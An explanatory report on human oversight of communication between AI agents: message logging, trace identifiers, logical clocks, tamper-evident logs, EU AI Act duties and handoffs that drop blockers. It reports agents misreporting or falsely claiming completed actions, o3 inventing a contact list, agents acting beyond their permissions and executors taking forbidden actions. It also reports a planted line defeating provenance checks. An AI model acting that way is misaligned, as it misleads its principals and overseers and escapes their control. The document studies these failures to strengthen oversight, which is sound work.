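# Human oversight of what AI agents tell and promise one another

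## What agents tell and promise one another, and what the overseer has to do

An AI agent is a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces text in reply to what it receives) running inside a software loop. In each round, the model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a database or an ordering system, and uses the result to plan the next step. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when the output of one becomes input for another. Companies already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write software, and some have begun to connect them. Connected agents pass one another facts, orders and promises, often faster than a person can read them. The overseer is the person responsible for monitoring these agents, with authority to stop or correct them.

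Every agent also acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. The principal bears the consequences when one agent misinforms another or promises something it cannot deliver.

### Agents, orchestrators and systems

These definitions largely follow Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. They define an agent by the loop, which excludes a model that answers one question and stops, as well as a fixed script that strings several model calls together. They also count each running copy of an agent as a separate agent, because each copy has its own context, which is the text available to the model when it produces its next output. Two copies with the same design can therefore hold different information about the same task.

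In some systems, an agent called an orchestrator divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents, and combines what they return. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that these other agents generally do not see the whole task, so if the orchestrator divides the work badly, the mistake affects every agent downstream. In systems without an orchestrator, each agent has a standing job, such as watching inventory or arranging transport, and contacts the others when its work affects theirs.

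The 2026 report draws on conversations with a selection of companies, few of which were deliberately building systems of connected agents as of the middle of that year. The main exception was coding tools, which start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Some customer-service systems also pass a query from a routing agent to a specialist agent, but usually only one agent is active at a time and the original request is handed over in full, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. The problems described here grow as companies relax those constraints.

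Reid and colleagues say an agent "plans" when it produces the kind of output we would associate with planning in a person, and they make no claim about what goes on inside it. We use "tell" and "promise" in the same way. A customer who receives a delivery date will arrange their week around it whether or not anything in the model resembles an intention to deliver.

### How information gets from one agent to another

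Here, a message is anything one agent passes to another, whether directly, as part of a handoff, or through a file or memory that several agents share.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, describes two arrangements for messages between agents. Subagents report their results to the main agent. Members of an "agent team" write to each other directly and claim work from a shared list of tasks. An overseer has more channels to watch in a team. With one main agent and four subagents, there are four channels, all leading to the main agent. In a team of five, ten pairs of agents could be writing to each other.

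A handoff transfers unfinished work and its accompanying text from one agent to another. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, documentation for its agent-building kit, gives the example of a support agent passing a refund request to a refund agent. The kit presents the handoff to the model as a tool, and the specialist agent then takes over the conversation for that branch of the work. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* also describes an alternative in which the main agent keeps responsibility for the final answer and calls on specialists as helpers. Either way, someone has to decide how much of the earlier conversation the next agent receives. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the options as the full history, a summary, or an excerpt that a search has picked out as relevant. The full history is expensive to process and fills the receiving agent's context, while a summary costs less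 but can omit an important detail.

Shared files and memory are harder to watch, because the agent that writes may have no reader in mind. Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025 one agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a plausible name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for the list while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. An overseer who read only the chat would have missed the file that kept the agents believing in the list.

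### Statements, instructions and commitments

The same words can have different effects depending on who says them. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a football match, where there is a foul when the referee calls "foul", but a player shouting it doesn't change the state of the game. This is the central idea of speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that treats utterances as actions. Designers of earlier multi-agent systems built the idea into their message formats. The format of KQML, one of the two best-known agent languages, distinguished telling another agent a fact to believe from commanding it to achieve something.

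Agents built on language models can write to each other in ordinary prose. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), this lets them negotiate meaning, clear up ambiguities and adapt as they go. The older formats, however, let a machine read and verify every message. With free text, the overseer (or a program working for the overseer) first has to establish what kind of act a sentence performs. Partly for this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide* revives the old labels, with types such as "inform", "request", "propose" and "accept". For oversight, a coarser division into statements, instructions and commitments helps a great deal, because each calls for a different check.

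The overseer checks whether a statement is true or false by comparing it with the world, or at least with its source. A statement's provenance is the record of its source and of what that source relied on.

An instruction can't be true or false, so what matters is whether the sender had the authority to give it. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, an orchestrator has the role of an operator or user towards its subagents, so they should give weight to its instructions. The orchestrator should treat what they send back as information, and if that contains an instruction, it should note the fact without treating the instruction as a command. Claude also need not obey agents that belong to other parties. These rules describe intended behaviour, and a company would be unwise to rely on them alone. Reid and colleagues describe a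 failure in which an agent that lacks permission for an action asks another agent that has it, and the second agent goes ahead, assuming that somebody approved the request.

A commitment is a promise by one party to another to do something when a condition holds. The promising party can keep it or break it, or someone entitled to do so can release that party from it, so the overseer has to check again after the promise is sent. The overseer can still learn something when the promise is made. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a promise presupposes the ability to keep it. A chatbot that offers to send a reminder tomorrow, but will not run again until the user writes, has made an empty promise. This differs from a broken promise because the agent's set-up already prevents the agent from keeping it when it is made. "A colleague will call you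 back" is also empty if the agent has no means of assigning the call, since one agent cannot directly commit another.

One experiment used 293 requests, such as "remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", to measure how often models promise what they cannot do or claim to have done it already. Four small open-weight models, which had no tools and no information about when they would run, did so in 45.9% of their responses. A frontier model did so in 4.4%, though that figure deserves some caution because the same model also graded the answers. All the responses were single replies to human users, so I would not apply either figure to promises between agents, but the lower one suggests that better models make fewer promises of this sort.

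The second type of failure in that study shows why the distinction is useful. "Reminder set" is a statement about the past, although it sounds like a promise kept, so the overseer can check it immediately by looking for the corresponding action in the log.

How often each type occurs depends heavily on the setting. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorted the messages of language-model agents playing *Among Us*, a game in which some players are secretly impostors. Most were directives, the class that includes instructions and suggestions. The researchers had expected promises to be rare because the game doesn't hold players to them. Agents that take orders from customers are in a very different position.

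### An invented example: a stock count that is ten times too high

Later sections return to the following invented case. A wholesaler runs four agents, which handle stock, planning, sales and transport. A warehouse report lists 1,400 units of one product, but the true count is 140.

| | From and to | Content | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Warehouse report to stock agent | "1,400 units, unconfirmed; recount before committing more than 500" | Statement, with a condition attached |
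| M2 | Stock agent to planning agent | "1,400 available" | Statement |
| M3 | Planning agent to sales agent | "Offer 1,000 by Friday" | Instruction |
| M4 | Sales agent to a customer's agent | A promise of 1,000 units by Friday | Commitment |
| M5 | Sales agent to transport agent | "Book two trucks" | Instruction |

The figure in M1 is wrong, but M1 also contains what the agents need to avoid harm. It marks the figure as unconfirmed and sets a blocker, meaning an unmet condition that forbids an action until someone with authority resolves it. This blocker forbids committing more than 500 units until there is a recount. M2 leaves out both. M2 would have been a bad message even if there had really been 1,400 units on the shelves, because nobody had yet confirmed the figure.

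From that point on, each agent acts sensibly on the information it has. An offer of 1,000 units is reasonable if 1,400 are available. The planning agent may well have general authority to direct the sales agent, but the blocker ruled out this particular offer, and the planning agent never received it. M4 then turns the error into an obligation. Tang and colleagues' rules would probably not catch the error, because they deal with an agent's tools and when it runs, and the sales agent may have the tools to place an order even though the stock is missing. M5 adds a cost that the company will incur even if the customer is forgiving.

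The pattern is plausible, although I know of no real incident that matches it exactly. In a similar illustration from Reid and colleagues' 2025 report, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and by the time a manager notices, other agents have ordered materials, rearranged the factory schedule and booked a fleet of trucks.

### Why reading each agent's log is not enough

Suppose the overseer has a complete log for every agent and reads them one at a time. No single log contains both the warning and the promise. The sales agent's log contains M3, M4 and M5, which show it receiving an instruction, carrying it out and arranging transport, with nothing amiss. The planning agent's log looks equally clean. Only the stock agent's log contains both M1 and M2, and the change between them looks like a slightly careless summary, because nothing in that log shows that a promise to a customer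 would depend on it.

Reid and colleagues call this condition "distributed multi-agent state", meaning that a task's information, reasoning and decisions are scattered across several contexts and the handoffs between them. To some extent developers want this. Anthropic's documentation recommends a subagent for side tasks that would otherwise flood the main conversation, since the subagent does the work in its own context and returns only a summary. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, goes further and argues that a subagent's real value lies in what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context. That may be good engineering, but it also means that the main agent's log will lack details an overseer may need. The overseer therefore needs a trace, a linked record of all the steps and messages that belong to one task, whichever agent produced them.

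### Who governs the agents

How much an overseer can see and change depends on who controls the agents involved. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance the interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system and can log, restrict or stop any of them on its own authority. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with common rules, which they have agreed among themselves or accepted from a mediator such as a marketplace. Each organisation controls only its own agents and relies on the rules to govern the others. In open environments, nobody governs the whole system. An agent may meet a counterpart that no one vouches for, so the sensible default is to distrust it, limit what the interaction can affect and verify as much as possible.

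The wholesaler's system fits the first setting up to M3, but the customer's agent belongs to someone else. The wholesaler might overlook this and place the whole system in the first setting. Reid and colleagues warn about this sort of misclassification, in which a company designs a system for human customers and a customer then starts using an agent that the company does not govern. If the two firms trade under a marketplace's rules, M4 falls under federated governance. Otherwise, it takes place in an open environment.

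The wholesaler can therefore correct M2 and withdraw M3 on its own. It cannot undo M4 alone, because an organisation that has made a commitment to another needs the other's cooperation, a contractual procedure or the law to undo it. All of these take place at human speed, while the customer's agent may have passed the promise on within seconds.

### The overseer's tasks

Before anything goes wrong, the overseer has to make sure that the system will record the exchanges, including who sent what to whom and on what basis, in a form that links M1 through M5 in one trace. Without this record, the overseer has little to work with later.

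The overseer monitors the agents while they run. In the example, the best moment to step in is before M4, when a correction would still take almost no effort. The overseer can rarely read everything, because reviewers quickly become overloaded. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that the American standards agency NIST has described meaningful real-time oversight of long-running autonomous processes as impossible in practice. That seems to me more a reason to choose carefully what to watch and where to make the agents wait for approval than a reason to give up on watching.

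If the promise goes out anyway and there are 140 units in the warehouse on Friday, the overseer has to trace the broken promise back through the instruction to the stock figure and find that the warning disappeared between M1 and M2. Blaming the sales agent, whose message caused the visible damage, would leave the fault uncorrected.

The next step is correction, which takes more than replacing 1,400 with 140 because other agents have already acted on the old figure. Someone must withdraw the offer, cancel the trucks and settle with the customer, and some of those steps require authority that the agents do not have.

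Finally, the overseer has to test whether these measures would work, for instance by planting a false stock count and seeing whether anyone catches it before an agent makes a promise based on it. Reid and colleagues recommend running such tests at the workload reviewers face in practice. As of April 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law* reported that no validated measures of human oversight in multi-agent settings had been published, so a company cannot yet look up how well its oversight should perform.

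## Recording what agents say to one another

An overseer can study a message afterwards only if software saved it at the time. The natural place to do this is the harness, the code around the model that runs its tools, assembles its context and delivers its messages. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that the harness write every record and keep the records where agents cannot change them, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. If the overseer asked the stock agent on Friday what it had told the planning agent, the stock agent would generate a new answer, which might not match M2.

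Many existing logs lack what an overseer needs. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that used a program to check stored agent logs against rules about the order of events, such as requiring approval before payment. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and distinguishes logs of whole runs, logs of single calls to a model or tool, and logs of communication between agents. A company can have a thorough log of model calls and still have no record that M2 went to the planning agent.

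### The record of one message

Here is a full record of M2, with the question that each field lets the overseer answer later.

| Field | Record of M2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Weekly offers, no. 118 | Which other messages belong to the same work? |
| Sender instance | Stock agent, copy 2 | Which running copy wrote this, and what did its context contain? |
| Receiver | Planning agent, copy 1 | Who may have acted on it? |
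| Principal | The wholesaler | On whose behalf did the sender act? |
| Time | Sent 09:00:10, received 09:00:11, each by the local clock | How old was the information when the receiver used it? |
| Text as sent | "1,400 available" | What did the sender claim? |
| Text as received | "1,400 available" | Did anything change on the way? |
| Parent message | M1 | What prompted this message? |
| Sources relied on | Warehouse report (M1), status "unconfirmed" | What does the claim rest on, and how reliable was it? |
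| Model version | Model requested and model that answered | Which other messages came from the same model? |

The two text fields match, so nothing altered M2 on the way. The warning disappeared earlier, when the stock agent turned M1 into M2. The overseer can see this by following M2's parent field back to M1 and comparing the wording. In other cases the two texts will differ, for instance because the receiver's harness cut a long message to fit the context. The harness should therefore save the text that entered the receiver's context.

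For M2 the parent and the source are the same message, but they often differ. If the planning agent had asked how many units were in stock, its question would be the parent and the warehouse report would still be the source. The harness can usually fill in the parent. The source is harder to identify, because a context may contain dozens of texts and nobody can easily tell which of them shaped a sentence. Shah and Kathrotia's format lists every piece of text that went in, which is complete but long. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) instead has each agent cite the messages it acts on, and treats the citation as an admission by that agent. The resulting list is much shorter, but an agent can cite the wrong message or leave one out, so it makes sense to keep both the full list and the citations.

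Each record needs a separate field for the status "unconfirmed". Shah and Kathrotia describe experiments on agents' long-term memory in which software merged older notes into shorter ones. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the merged note kept a claim but dropped the source's restrictions on using it. Unauthorised actions followed, but storing a label with each note eliminated them. M2 lost its warning in much the same way. A label that the harness copies from record to record would have survived the stock agent's paraphrase. However, a model often has to choose the label initially, and it may choose badly.

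Provenance fields can also be forged. In the study of stored logs, one planted line of text defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by tying each piece of returned data to a tool call that the harness had made. The wholesaler's system should likewise list "warehouse report" as a source only if the harness fetched that report.

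The record needs both the model name the company requested and the name of the release that responded, because one requested name can cover several releases. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of a widely used open standard for monitoring software, gives the example of a request for "gpt-4" answered by "gpt-4-0613". If the stock agent began dropping warnings on the day the provider changed the release, only the longer name would show that the release had changed.

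### How traces connect the messages

Engineers at Google faced a similar problem with ordinary software, where one web search could involve thousands of machines, each with its own log. Their 2010 paper on Dapper, Google's internal tracing system, describes a solution that most later tools have adopted. The system gives each request a trace identifier, which is passed along with every call from one machine to the next. Each unit of work, called a span, gets its own identifier and stores the identifier of its parent, the span that triggered it. A program can collect all spans with the same trace identifier and arrange them in a tree. For the wholesaler, M1 through M5 would share one trace identifier, and the span for M3 would list the span for M2 as its parent.

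*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to agents. Its tool, llmmas-otel, wraps an existing system and creates spans for the whole run, its phases, each agent's steps, and each call to a model or tool. Each message gets two spans, one for sending and one for receiving. The tool can put the trace identifiers into the message when it is sent and restore them when it is received, which links the two spans without guessing which messages belong together. If an agent's software fails to pass the identifiers on, the trace breaks at that point.

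Each message span in llmmas-otel contains the sender, the receiver, a message identifier, the channel, a short preview and a hash. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. If the hashes at the sender's and receiver's ends differ, the message changed on the way, but the overseer still needs the full text to see what changed.

The tool builds on OpenTelemetry, whose conventions give each field a fixed name so that companies can combine logs from different products. The conventions for agents cover the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, and the model. In the version of the agent page cited above, the standard neither requires nor recommends an attribute that identifies the principal, so a company has to add that field itself.

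These conventions are still unfinished. The OpenTelemetry project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and as of 21 August they had the status "Development" and no official release, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry. The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now only points to the new location. Field names have already changed. Greptime (2026), another vendor, lists a version that replaced "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". An overseer who searches for the old name will find none of the newer records and may conclude that nothing happened, so each log should include the version of the conventions it follows.

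The default settings matter even more for oversight, because the conventions make recording the text of messages opt-in. A standard trace therefore contains names, times and model versions but no wording. It would show the overseer that M1 reached the stock agent and that M2 left it ten seconds later, but not that the warning was missing.

### Why clock times can put messages in the wrong order

Each computer stamps its records with its own clock, and clocks disagree. Suppose the sales agent runs on a server whose clock is 40 seconds slow. The last two columns of this table show two ways of marking order without clocks.

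| Event | True time | Time in the log | Lamport number | Vector (warehouse, stock, planning, sales) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse system sends M1 | 09:00:00 | 09:00:00 | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Stock agent sends M2 | 09:00:10 | 09:00:10 | 3 | (1, 2, 0, 0) |
| Planning agent sends M3 | 09:00:25 | 09:00:25 | 5 | (1, 2, 2, 0) |
| Sales agent sends M4 | 09:00:35 | 08:59:55 | 7 | (1, 2, 2, 2) |
| Sales agent sends M5 | 09:00:38 | 08:59:58 | 8 | (1, 2, 2, 3) |

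An overseer who sorts the log by time will read M4 first, so the sales agent will appear to have promised 1,000 units before anyone had mentioned stock, as if it had made up the figure. The overseer can spot the error by checking the receiving times. If M3 reached the sales agent one second after the planning agent sent it, the log shows it arriving 39 seconds before it was sent. The overseer would not see this discrepancy if the log recorded only one time per message.

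Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, showed in 1978 how to order events without relying on clocks. Each agent keeps a counter and adds one for every event, including sending or receiving a message. The sender attaches its number to the message. The receiver sets its counter to the larger of that number and its own, then adds one. For example, the stock agent receives M1 with the number 1, moves its own counter to 2, and sends M2 with the number 3. An event that could have influenced another always has the smaller number, so sorting by number puts M1 through M5 in the right order even if the clocks are wrong.

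The reverse doesn't hold, because an event with a lower Lamport number may have had no way to influence one with a higher number. Suppose the warehouse recounts and tells the stock agent "140" just after M2 has gone out. The stock agent receives this correction as event 4, and the sales agent sends its promise as event 7. Someone reading the numbers might conclude that the sales agent promised the goods after the correction was known, although no message had carried the correction to it.

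Vector clocks, which Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern developed independently in the late 1980s, can make the distinction. Each agent keeps a list of counters, one for every agent, and attaches it to each message. The receiver compares the attached list with its own, keeps the larger number at each position, and adds one to its own counter. One event could have influenced another if and only if no number in its list is larger than the matching number in the other list and at least one is smaller. The stock agent's receipt of the correction has the list (2, 3, 0, 0), and M4 has (1, 2, 2, 2). Each list is larger than the other in two positions, so neither event could have influenced the other through the recorded messages. The sales agent had no information about the recount when it made its promise.

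Vector clocks show what an agent could have known, but an agent may receive a correction and ignore it. Each clock also needs an entry for every agent, which becomes awkward when a system starts dozens of short-lived copies. Vector clocks don't measure elapsed time, so the overseer still needs ordinary clocks to decide whether a delivery came "by Friday". In a simple chain such as M1 to M5, the parent fields already give the right order. Vector clocks become useful when several branches of work run at once and the overseer wants to know which branches a correction had reached.

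Both kinds of logical clock miss any influence that travels outside the recorded messages. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request. The system cannot detect that the first request led to the second.

### What a log of messages misses

A shared file, such as the empty contact list in the AI Village, works rather like that telephone call. The harness can treat each write as a message with no named recipient and each read as receipt of that message. It then needs to record who wrote the file, which version each reader saw, and the writer's counters, so that the order of events can be traced when agents communicate through the file. The same applies to shared memory, where an entry may affect an agent weeks after the run that produced it.

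An agent can also lose information without exchanging any message. When a context fills up, many harnesses compact it by having a model replace the older part with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which compaction kept on average only 17% of the conditions that users had set, and agents usually did worse with compaction than without it. So even if the record proved that M1 reached the stock agent intact, the condition about a recount could still be lost before the agent wrote M2.

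To make this visible, the harness has to record each compaction, with a pointer to the full text and a list of the conditions that survived. A simple program can match characters to check whether order numbers and names are still there. Checking a paraphrased condition takes another model call, which adds cost and can go wrong. In the same tests, most conditions survived when a separate step extracted and pinned them. On a benchmark of programming tasks, agents solved as many tasks when old tool results were replaced with short placeholders as when they were summarised, and the placeholders cost less.

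Deleted text can also continue to affect a model's decisions. Servers that run language models often keep intermediate results, known as a key-value cache, to avoid repeating calculations. In one audit that Shah and Kathrotia describe, covering seven families of open-weight models, cached results from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the text sent to the model no longer included that work. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly where a server keeps a session open when work is interrupted, so it may not affect many deployments, but reviewers could not detect it from a message log alone.

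### Making changes to the log visible

After a costly failure, someone may want to change the log. The vendor of the stock agent, for example, would benefit if M2 read "1,400, unconfirmed". Du and Chen point out that logs written for debugging don't prove who wrote each entry or in what order, and that gaps in them can go unnoticed.

Hash chaining makes later edits detectable because each new record includes the hash of the record before it. If someone rewrites M2, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. To hide the edit, they would have to alter every later record too. A person with full control of the store can do this, because computing new hashes takes very little time. Shah and Kathrotia explicitly exclude attacks by such an operator from those they defend against.

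Du and Chen address this by letting other parties check the record against a published hash. Agents sign their messages with secret keys. At the end of each time window, the recorder combines the hashes of all messages in that window into a single hash, the Merkle root, then signs and publishes it. The machine vendor, the operator, the insurer and the regulator can each keep a copy of the root, so any later change to that window's messages would produce a mismatch. If someone deletes a message that a later one cites, the broken citation reveals the deletion. The guarantees assume that nobody steals a signing key and that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel. A shared file outside that channel would defeat them.

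Shah and Kathrotia leave two further attacks open. An attacker could flood the log with events, or steer an agent onto a route that the harness doesn't record. Even a complete, unaltered log can be unreadable, because agents' messages may drift beyond what people can follow, as Reid and colleagues warn. It can also contain false claims, since a signature on "1,400 available" proves only who sent the message.

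### What experiments with agent logs have found

Seyedghorban and colleagues used llmmas-otel to see how far a small disturbance spreads. They ran 30 programming tasks five times under each of three conditions: no fault, a one-second delay to the planning phase's first model call, and a one-second delay to a message from one agent to the next. They divided the extra running time by the length of the delay, so a result of 1 means that a one-second delay lengthened the run by one second.

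| System | Delay to a model call (mean) | Delay to a message (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration with two agents | 1.053 | 1.295 |
| ChatDev, a team of software-writing agents | 48.1 | 59.2 |

In ChatDev, a one-second delay therefore went with nearly a minute of extra running time on average. The medians were far lower, at 13.9 for the model call and 6.6 for the message, which means a few very slow runs pushed up the averages. Delaying a message had the higher average but the lower median, so the result doesn't establish that it does more damage than delaying a model call. Some of the apparent effect may also be chance, because the same task can unfold differently from run to run and the paper doesn't report how much ChatDev's running time varies without faults.

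The tool can also drop messages or cut them short, which is closer to what happened between M1 and M2, but the published trials cover only delays. Its more solid contribution is to give normal and faulty runs traces with the same structure, so people can compare them step by step. They have to do this themselves for now, because the tool doesn't yet summarise the differences or rank likely causes.

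Shah and Kathrotia tested their richer records on 240 runs with planted faults. They report that the records pointed to the original fault and exposed rule violations that ordinary logs missed. The checks that need no model reportedly took microseconds. These results are encouraging, but the researchers designed both the faults and the records, so a real failure might involve something the format has no field for. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude in their survey that a detailed log may not contain enough evidence.

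### What it costs to keep the text

A log that saves every input in full grows quickly, because a model usually receives its whole history again in every round. If an agent works for 100 rounds and each adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the log will hold about 5 million tokens. Storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash reduces that to about 100,000.

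Recording only a sample of the runs saves more, and companies often do this with ordinary software. The first production version of Dapper kept roughly one trace in 1,024, which was enough to find slow servers. Sampling would be a poor way to monitor promises, because the record of a broken promise would almost certainly be missing. Shah and Kathrotia add that when part of a conversation enters an agent's permanent memory, the original has to remain available for as long as the memory does. Otherwise, the memory's source field will point to text that no longer exists.

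Privacy is a reason to record less, because messages between agents can contain customers' names, complaints and payment details. An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* required any tool that captures prompts and answers to let users switch the capture off, and listed data privacy first among its reasons. Recording can also weaken confidentiality within a company. The transport agent may have no access to customers' prices, but anyone who can read a trace that joins all the agents' messages can see them.

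Shah and Kathrotia suggest splitting the log. The widely readable part contains identifiers in the form of keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key, and the full text is kept in an encrypted or access-controlled store. A plain hash wouldn't hide a short message, because anyone who suspects that M2 has the form "[number] available" could hash that message with every number up to 10,000 and see which one matches. Splitting the log also lets the company delete the text when a customer asks it to erase personal data, while leaving the chain of hashes intact. The TrueFoundry post recommends deciding, before switching on text capture, what to filter out, how long to keep the rest and who may retrieve it.

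### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for systems that it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or access to education, or if it forms part of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device.

Four articles matter most here:

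- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* sets out, the log must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, to follow the system once it is on the market, and to monitor its operation.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it runs. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.
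- **Article 19** requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.
- **Article 26** requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to give the task of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

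Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention messages between agents. A provider could hardly identify the risks of a multi-agent system without records of those messages, but the Act largely lets providers choose what to log. It prescribes particular entries only for systems that remotely identify people by their faces or other bodily features.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation adopted in July, citing delays in technical standards and national enforcement arrangements that had made compliance harder than expected. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all four articles. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems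 under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The Annex III date had been 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. Companies do not have to meet the logging obligation until the new dates, although Du and Chen describe it as already in force.

The wholesaler's agents probably fall outside both annexes, because selling stock to another business is not a listed use. If the company had the same agents screen job applicants, the duties would apply from December 2027. Even then, six months is only a minimum. A customer may bring a claim over a failed delivery much later, and if the company has already deleted M1, it will have lost the only record of the warning.

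## Handing work from one agent to another

An agent that takes over unfinished work usually sees only the text that comes with it, just as the planning agent saw only "1,400 available".

To continue the work safely, the receiver needs to know the goal, so that it can tell when it has finished, and the state of the work, including failed attempts. It also needs the evidence behind each claim, because a figure of 1,400 deserves more trust after a recount. The handoff should list open questions and the actions they block. It should also state what the receiver is authorized to do, since the sender's permissions don't automatically pass to it. Finally, it should include open commitments, for which the next section describes a ledger, because the receiver may otherwise break a promise it doesn't know about.

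### Free text, fixed forms and pointers

In free text, the sender decides what to mention. That suits unusual cases, but the reader can't tell what was left out. "1,400 available" looks the same whether the report contained no warning or the sender left one out.

A schema is a fixed set of fields that every handoff must fill in. It makes gaps visible because software can reject a message whose blocker field is empty. But it can't stop the sender from writing "none" in that field by mistake.

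A pointer is a reference to the full record, such as a file path or the identifier of M1. It takes up almost no space, but it helps only if the receiver has access to the record and opens it.

A system can combine a schema with a pointer. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes three agents that carry out engineering simulations, such as calculating the stress in a loaded part. One agent clarifies the problem with an engineer, another plans the simulation, and a third builds the model. They hand over only documents with a fixed layout, not their internal reasoning. For each step, the plan states the objective, the approach and how to check the result. The engineer must approve the plan before the third agent starts. A record of every attempt stays on disk, so when a step fails, the agent can look up which fixes have already failed.

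The third agent doesn't receive the original problem description, so every step of the plan has to make sense by itself. The system passed 16 of 18 test runs, with another AI model playing the engineer. That result covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the fixed documents contributed.

### How a requirement becomes a remark

A handoff can mention a blocker without making clear that it must stop the work. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline when the required security approval is missing. The handoff mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that can follow later. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and chooses to send the summary anyway.

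Sun and colleagues describe a blocker with four fields:

- **Stop status:** whether the action is forbidden at the moment.
- **Prerequisite:** what has to happen before the action becomes permissible.
- **Responsible authority:** who can resolve the matter.
- **Fallback:** what the agent may do in the meantime.

In the experiment, a reviewer with access to the full policy first identified the blocker. A separate step then produced the handoff. Finally, an executor that saw the handoff and the goal, but not the policy, chose from a list of possible actions. The main experiment had 1,296 such episodes with six model configurations. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in every episode, so any loss happened afterwards.

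In some episodes, the researchers kept the blocker unchanged in the handoff. In others, they had the writer shorten it, fit it into an existing plan or pass the approval question to the next agent. They counted a blocker as deactivated if the handoff no longer made the action wait for the prerequisite. This could happen because a field was missing or because the text presented a required stop as advice.

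| Type of handoff | Blocker deactivated | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker passed on unchanged | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Summary through several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Approval left to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Blocker fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Similar past case cited as precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
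| Apparent agreement among agents | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Summary that keeps the schema | 27.8% | 0.0% |

The rate of damaged handoffs and the rate of forbidden actions don't rise together. Summarising through several steps deactivated almost every blocker, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to forbidden actions about twice as often. In roughly two thirds of the episodes with multi-step summaries, the executor did nothing forbidden, so an overseer who counts only forbidden actions would miss most of the damaged handoffs.

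Models also differed widely in how often they chose a forbidden action. DeepSeek V4 Pro in thinking mode did so in 58.3% of its episodes. GPT-5.4-mini never did, although 22.7% of the handoffs in its episodes no longer conveyed that the blocker was binding.

A company can't use these rates to predict how often its own handoffs will fail. The office tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of actions, and the researchers introduced the distorting pressures on purpose. They also told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and mere caveats as non-binding, so an agent without that instruction might stop more often.

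The classification of damaged handoffs looks fairly reliable. Five other models judged 240 handoffs without knowing how the researchers had produced them, and their majority verdict matched the original classification in 93% of cases. Agreement was only 65% on whether the handoff identified the responsible authority, so results about that field deserve more caution.

### Repairing a damaged handoff

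Sun and colleagues then tested whether repairing the text would change what the next agent did. They ran 64 handoffs, 95.3% of them with a deactivated blocker, through two executor set-ups each, for a total of 128 runs for every version in this table.

| Version of the 64 handoffs | Executor recognised the blocker | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields restored | 99.2% | 0.0% |
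| All except stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except prerequisite | 90.6% | 0.0% |
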